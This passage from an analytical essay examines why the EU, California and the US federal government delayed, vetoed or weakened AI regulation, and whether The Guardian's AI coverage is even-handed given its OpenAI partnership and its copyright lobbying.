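The final law also contains provisions that a lobbyist would not have asked for. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it added a ban on non-consensual sexual images to the Act and gave companies three extra months, instead of six, to start marking AI-generated content. But it also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct reach, which was a real concession to manufacturers.

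The new law postponed most of the high-risk duties but did not remove them. Raposo (2026) criticises this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Industry did not gain very much, which is a reason to doubt that it dictated the terms.

The wait for standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, while pressure helps explain why the Commission gave up its July position and why so few politicians fought for the old date. The Commission's proposal would have started the duties soon after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law kept those dates but dropped the link to the standards. This gives businesses certainty, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready early. If the standards are ready in good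 time and the EU postpones the duties again, the official reason for the delay will look much weaker. The Commission's internal advice from the summer of 2025 and its notes of meetings with American officials would be even better evidence of why it changed its position.

### California and Washington

The part of the explanation about Trump fits the American cases less well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, when Biden was still president. Trump himself decided to repeal Biden's order, so pressure from his administration can't explain the repeal. Industry may have influenced Trump, and a column in Computing's *IT Essentials* argued that technology companies had "invested in a regime that would do their bidding". But Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, and because the party generally dislikes regulation, it did not need much persuading.

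Either lobbying or Newsom's stated reason, that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, could explain the veto. Both were present at the time, so we can't tell from the veto alone which one was decisive. His decision on SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, is better evidence. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as before, and imposes its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If selecting models by size had been his decisive objection, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too.

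SB 53 differs from SB 1047 most in what it requires of companies. They must publish their safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. SB 53 dropped the annual outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have cost at least ten times as much. This suggests that the burden on companies, which they had lobbied against, mattered more to Newsom than he admitted in his veto message.

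A more generous reading is that Newsom could consistently reject a crude threshold in SB 1047 and accept it in SB 53, because such a threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. He had also asked for rules based on evidence. After the veto he appointed a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers, both of which are in SB 53. Staff analyses of SB 1047 from before the veto would help decide between the two readings, especially if they show whether anyone in Newsom's office raised the problem of size before the companies did.

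Industry pressure also failed completely in at least one case. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's main tax and spending bill. Major technology companies supported the ban, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. According to Lewis Silkin's update, opponents said it would have weakened protection for consumers, privacy and children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition's strength, because the ban's supporters had little reason to vote for it once it was clearly going to fail. Even Ted Cruz, its chief advocate, voted to remove it. Still, the companies lost despite having a friendly president and a Republican majority in both chambers. If the ban had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

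## How even-handed the coverage is

Some critics of AI news coverage say journalists repeat what technology companies tell them, while others say journalists frighten readers and so build support for regulation. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, discusses both complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that most research suggests coverage is generally positive and led by industry. Many technologists, however, complain in private about relentlessly negative stories on "killer robots", and the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has described an "AI panic" in which talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms.

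A newspaper that prints a technology company's exaggerated warning about AI without checking it is being alarmist and repeating the industry's message at the same time. Tobitt (2024), in *Copyright, news and gen AI*, quotes Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into AI, on "exaggerated predictions of an AI-driven apocalypse" from some technology firms.

### Whom journalists quote

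The main British evidence on sources is *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), an analysis of 760 articles from eight months of reporting in six outlets. The outlets were The Guardian, the Telegraph, the Mail, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired, according to Wolfson College's notice for a talk on the research (*Making Robots Public*, 2019).

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles in its sample were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, and most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry sources outnumbered academics by nearly two to one and government sources by six to one. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the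 problem a company said it would solve.

These figures combine all six outlets, so The Guardian may have done better or worse than the average. The study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. If The Guardian followed the left-leaning pattern, its readers read more about the kinds of harm that the EU AI Act later addressed through its high-risk rules. Giving more space to these harms is a choice of subject, as is writing mostly about investment.

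The 2018 proportions are not a reliable guide to stories about legislation. Reporters covering a new product have to rely on the company that made it, whereas reporters covering a bill can quote legislators, campaigners and officials. Companies also disagree about regulation, so an article on SB 1047 that quoted only OpenAI and Anthropic would have relied entirely on industry and still given both sides.

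### How alarming the coverage is

An automated analysis compared the tone of 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in The Guardian, The New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo. Software scored each article by how closely its words were related to a list of positive and negative terms, with higher scores meaning a more positive tone. The average was -0.02 for The Guardian, -0.15 for The New York Times, 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo. Scores for individual Guardian articles typically varied by about one point, so the 0.1-point gap between The Guardian and Wired, a technology magazine, is very small.

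Coverage in the four outlets became more critical over the decade, and more than half of the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, cyberattacks or disinformation. The number of articles about governance, including debates on regulation, rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. These articles often mentioned surveillance and bias, as expected, since an article about a proposed law has to explain what the law is meant to prevent. The governance count combines all four outlets and does not show whether an article favoured regulation.

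The most awkward result for The Guardian comes from *An Alien in the Newsroom*, a University of Málaga study by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024). They collected 1,682 headlines published by ten newspapers in Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the US from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. They scored each one for "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control. The Guardian had the second-highest score, behind the Manchester Evening News and just ahead of The New York Times. Its score fell by 6.23 percent after ChatGPT appeared, even though it published almost five times as many headlines about AI as before.

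However, the index measures more than alarm. It combines nine features of a headline. Some are clearly relevant, such as describing AI as if it were a person or mentioning that it could escape control. Others are features of popular headlines in general, including questions, the future tense, pronouns and easy words. A headline asking whether Parliament will regulate AI would score on at least two of these, even if the article itself was calm. The nine features are also only loosely related. Their reliability coefficient, which measures how far they reflect one underlying quality, was 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually look for.

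Sanguinetti and Palomo partly attribute The Guardian's score to its critical opinion pieces by well-known people and to its need for headlines that attract clicks from a worldwide audience. Their sample therefore mixes news with signed comment. Across the ten newspapers, positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, although the negative share grew. The study probably shows that The Guardian wrote more dramatic headlines about AI than most of the other newspapers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the articles were fair.

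Newer research looks at which harms the news covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find and classify the harms in them. About 40 percent of the articles reported at least one. The British articles that did so covered these subjects most often:

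| Type of harm | Share of British articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns | 38.0% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.8% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% |

Failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems themselves, the category closest to the fear of losing control of AI, appeared in no more than a fifth of them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion study by the same researchers, covered 27 countries over the same period and sorted the harms into six groups. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. British readers in these years were therefore more likely to read about fraud or lost jobs than about extinction. But the British percentages are national totals, which could hide large differences between newspapers.

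Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning only in the US, where left-leaning outlets wrote more about social and economic harm than right-leaning ones did. When covering the safety of AI systems, outlets on the left tended to describe unreliable products, while those on the right focused on mass harm or extinction. This last contrast rests on examples, and American politics is a poor guide to a British newspaper. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a left-leaning outlet will be more likely to warn of extinction.

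None of these studies can show that coverage exaggerated a danger. A story about police arresting the wrong person because of facial recognition counts as negative even if it is entirely accurate. To find exaggeration, a researcher would have to compare articles with the evidence available at the time.

None of these studies isolates coverage of legislation, which is what a charge of bias about AI regulation concerns. General coverage of AI includes phone launches, medical research and chess programs, and a newspaper could report all of these favourably while giving only one side of the argument over a bill. A proper test would count the supporters and opponents quoted in every Guardian news article on SB 1047, for example. It would also check whether the articles explained the best arguments on each side, and compare them with another newspaper's articles on the same events.

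The bigger problem may be neglect. H/Advisors' *AI, newsrooms, and the policy gap* (2026) reports the journalist Tom Bristow's view that British coverage swings between catastrophe and euphoria, and argues that governance is "chronically underreported". That sounds plausible, but H/Advisors, a public relations consultancy, gives no data, and Bristow was launching a daily briefing to fill the gap.

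### The newspaper's own interests

Guardian Media Group, which publishes The Guardian, has a partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies the newspaper reports on. OpenAI (2025) announced on 14 February 2025 that ChatGPT would show extended summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links, and that the group would use the business version of ChatGPT to develop products and tools. The announcement does not give the deal's value or mention any role for OpenAI in deciding what The Guardian publishes.

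The partnership gives the publisher some reason to want ChatGPT to succeed. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a press release from a British think tank, describes a small test in which researchers put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used The Guardian as a source in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other outlet. The Guardian was also the top source for Google's Gemini, at 53 percent, while the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from its content, did not appear in either tool's answers. The Guardian's prominence may therefore owe as much to its rivals' absence as to its agreement with OpenAI. That prominence is also worth less if few people go on to visit the newspaper's website, and IPPR notes that Google users click on news links much less often when an AI summary appears.

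Guardian Media Group has also lobbied for stronger protection against AI companies. In a written submission to the Lords inquiry, which Tobitt quotes, it described the use of publishers' work without payment as a "one sided bargain". It wanted AI companies to get a website's permission before collecting its content, instead of leaving publishers to opt out after training had begun. It said, for example, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was scraping British news sites without publishing the code that would let them block it.

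Anna Bateson, the group's chief executive, made the same case in person to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 27 February 2024. She said that copyright was "the most important thing" for the government to protect, according to the transcript, *The future of news* (2024). Asked about AI policy more widely, she said it probably went beyond her knowledge or experience. Her evidence was about who gets paid for journalism and did not address whether a government should test frontier models.

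Two years later the group founded SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, with the BBC, the Financial Times, the Telegraph and Sky News (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping*). According to SPUR's *Frequently asked questions*, it is a non-profit body that develops standards so that publishers can control and monitor how AI companies use their work, and charge for it if they choose. It does not negotiate licences for its members, who can make their own deals, so The Guardian can belong to SPUR and keep its agreement with OpenAI. The coalition later grew to 36 publishers and affiliated organisations.

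The publishers have not yet got the law they want. In March 2026 the Lords committee urged the government to rule out an opt-out system, in which AI companies could train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). The government shared many of the committee's concerns but wanted to move more slowly towards legislation, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*.

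These interests could bias The Guardian's coverage in opposite directions. The partnership might make it gentler towards OpenAI, which has opposed some regulation, while the copyright campaign gives its publisher a reason to welcome stricter laws and unflattering stories about AI companies. But a stronger copyright law would also make agreements like the one with OpenAI more valuable, because AI companies have little reason to pay for journalism they can legally use for free.

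How much the publisher stands to gain also depends on the law. The EU AI Act's rules on copyright and training material help newspapers directly, and the wider British bill that ministers discussed in 2025 could also have affected The Guardian's income. SB 1047 did not address copyright, and Newsom vetoed it more than four months before the OpenAI partnership began. Commercial interest is therefore a weak explanation for any slant in The Guardian's coverage of the California bill. It is also a weak explanation for any difference between The Guardian and the Telegraph, which takes the same side on copyright.

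Another commercial pressure comes from readers. Bateson told the committee that The Guardian relies on voluntary support, and that people tend to give when a story is distinctive or provokes an emotional reaction. This could encourage frightening stories about AI, though she said that relying on readers' support also rewards investigations. Careful investigation is the best way to correct a company's exaggerated claims.

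A commercial interest does not necessarily affect coverage. Bateson, the chief executive, said that the editor was "completely independent" and that the commercial side had no influence on journalists. A chief executive could be expected to say this, but it is more credible than it would be at a newspaper with an ordinary owner because the Scott Trust appoints the editor. This arrangement is better at protecting journalists from instructions than at stopping them from being cautious about a business partner.

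The content studies cannot show whether the partnership with OpenAI affected The Guardian's coverage, because the most recent articles in them date from October 2024, four months before it began. The Guardian's first report on the delayed British bill appeared in the same month as OpenAI's announcement and included the claim that ministers were afraid of putting off AI companies. A newspaper anxious to please the industry might have left that out, but a single story proves little. A better test would compare The Guardian's articles about OpenAI before and after February 2025 with its articles about AI companies that had no such agreement, and with the coverage in a newspaper that had not signed one.
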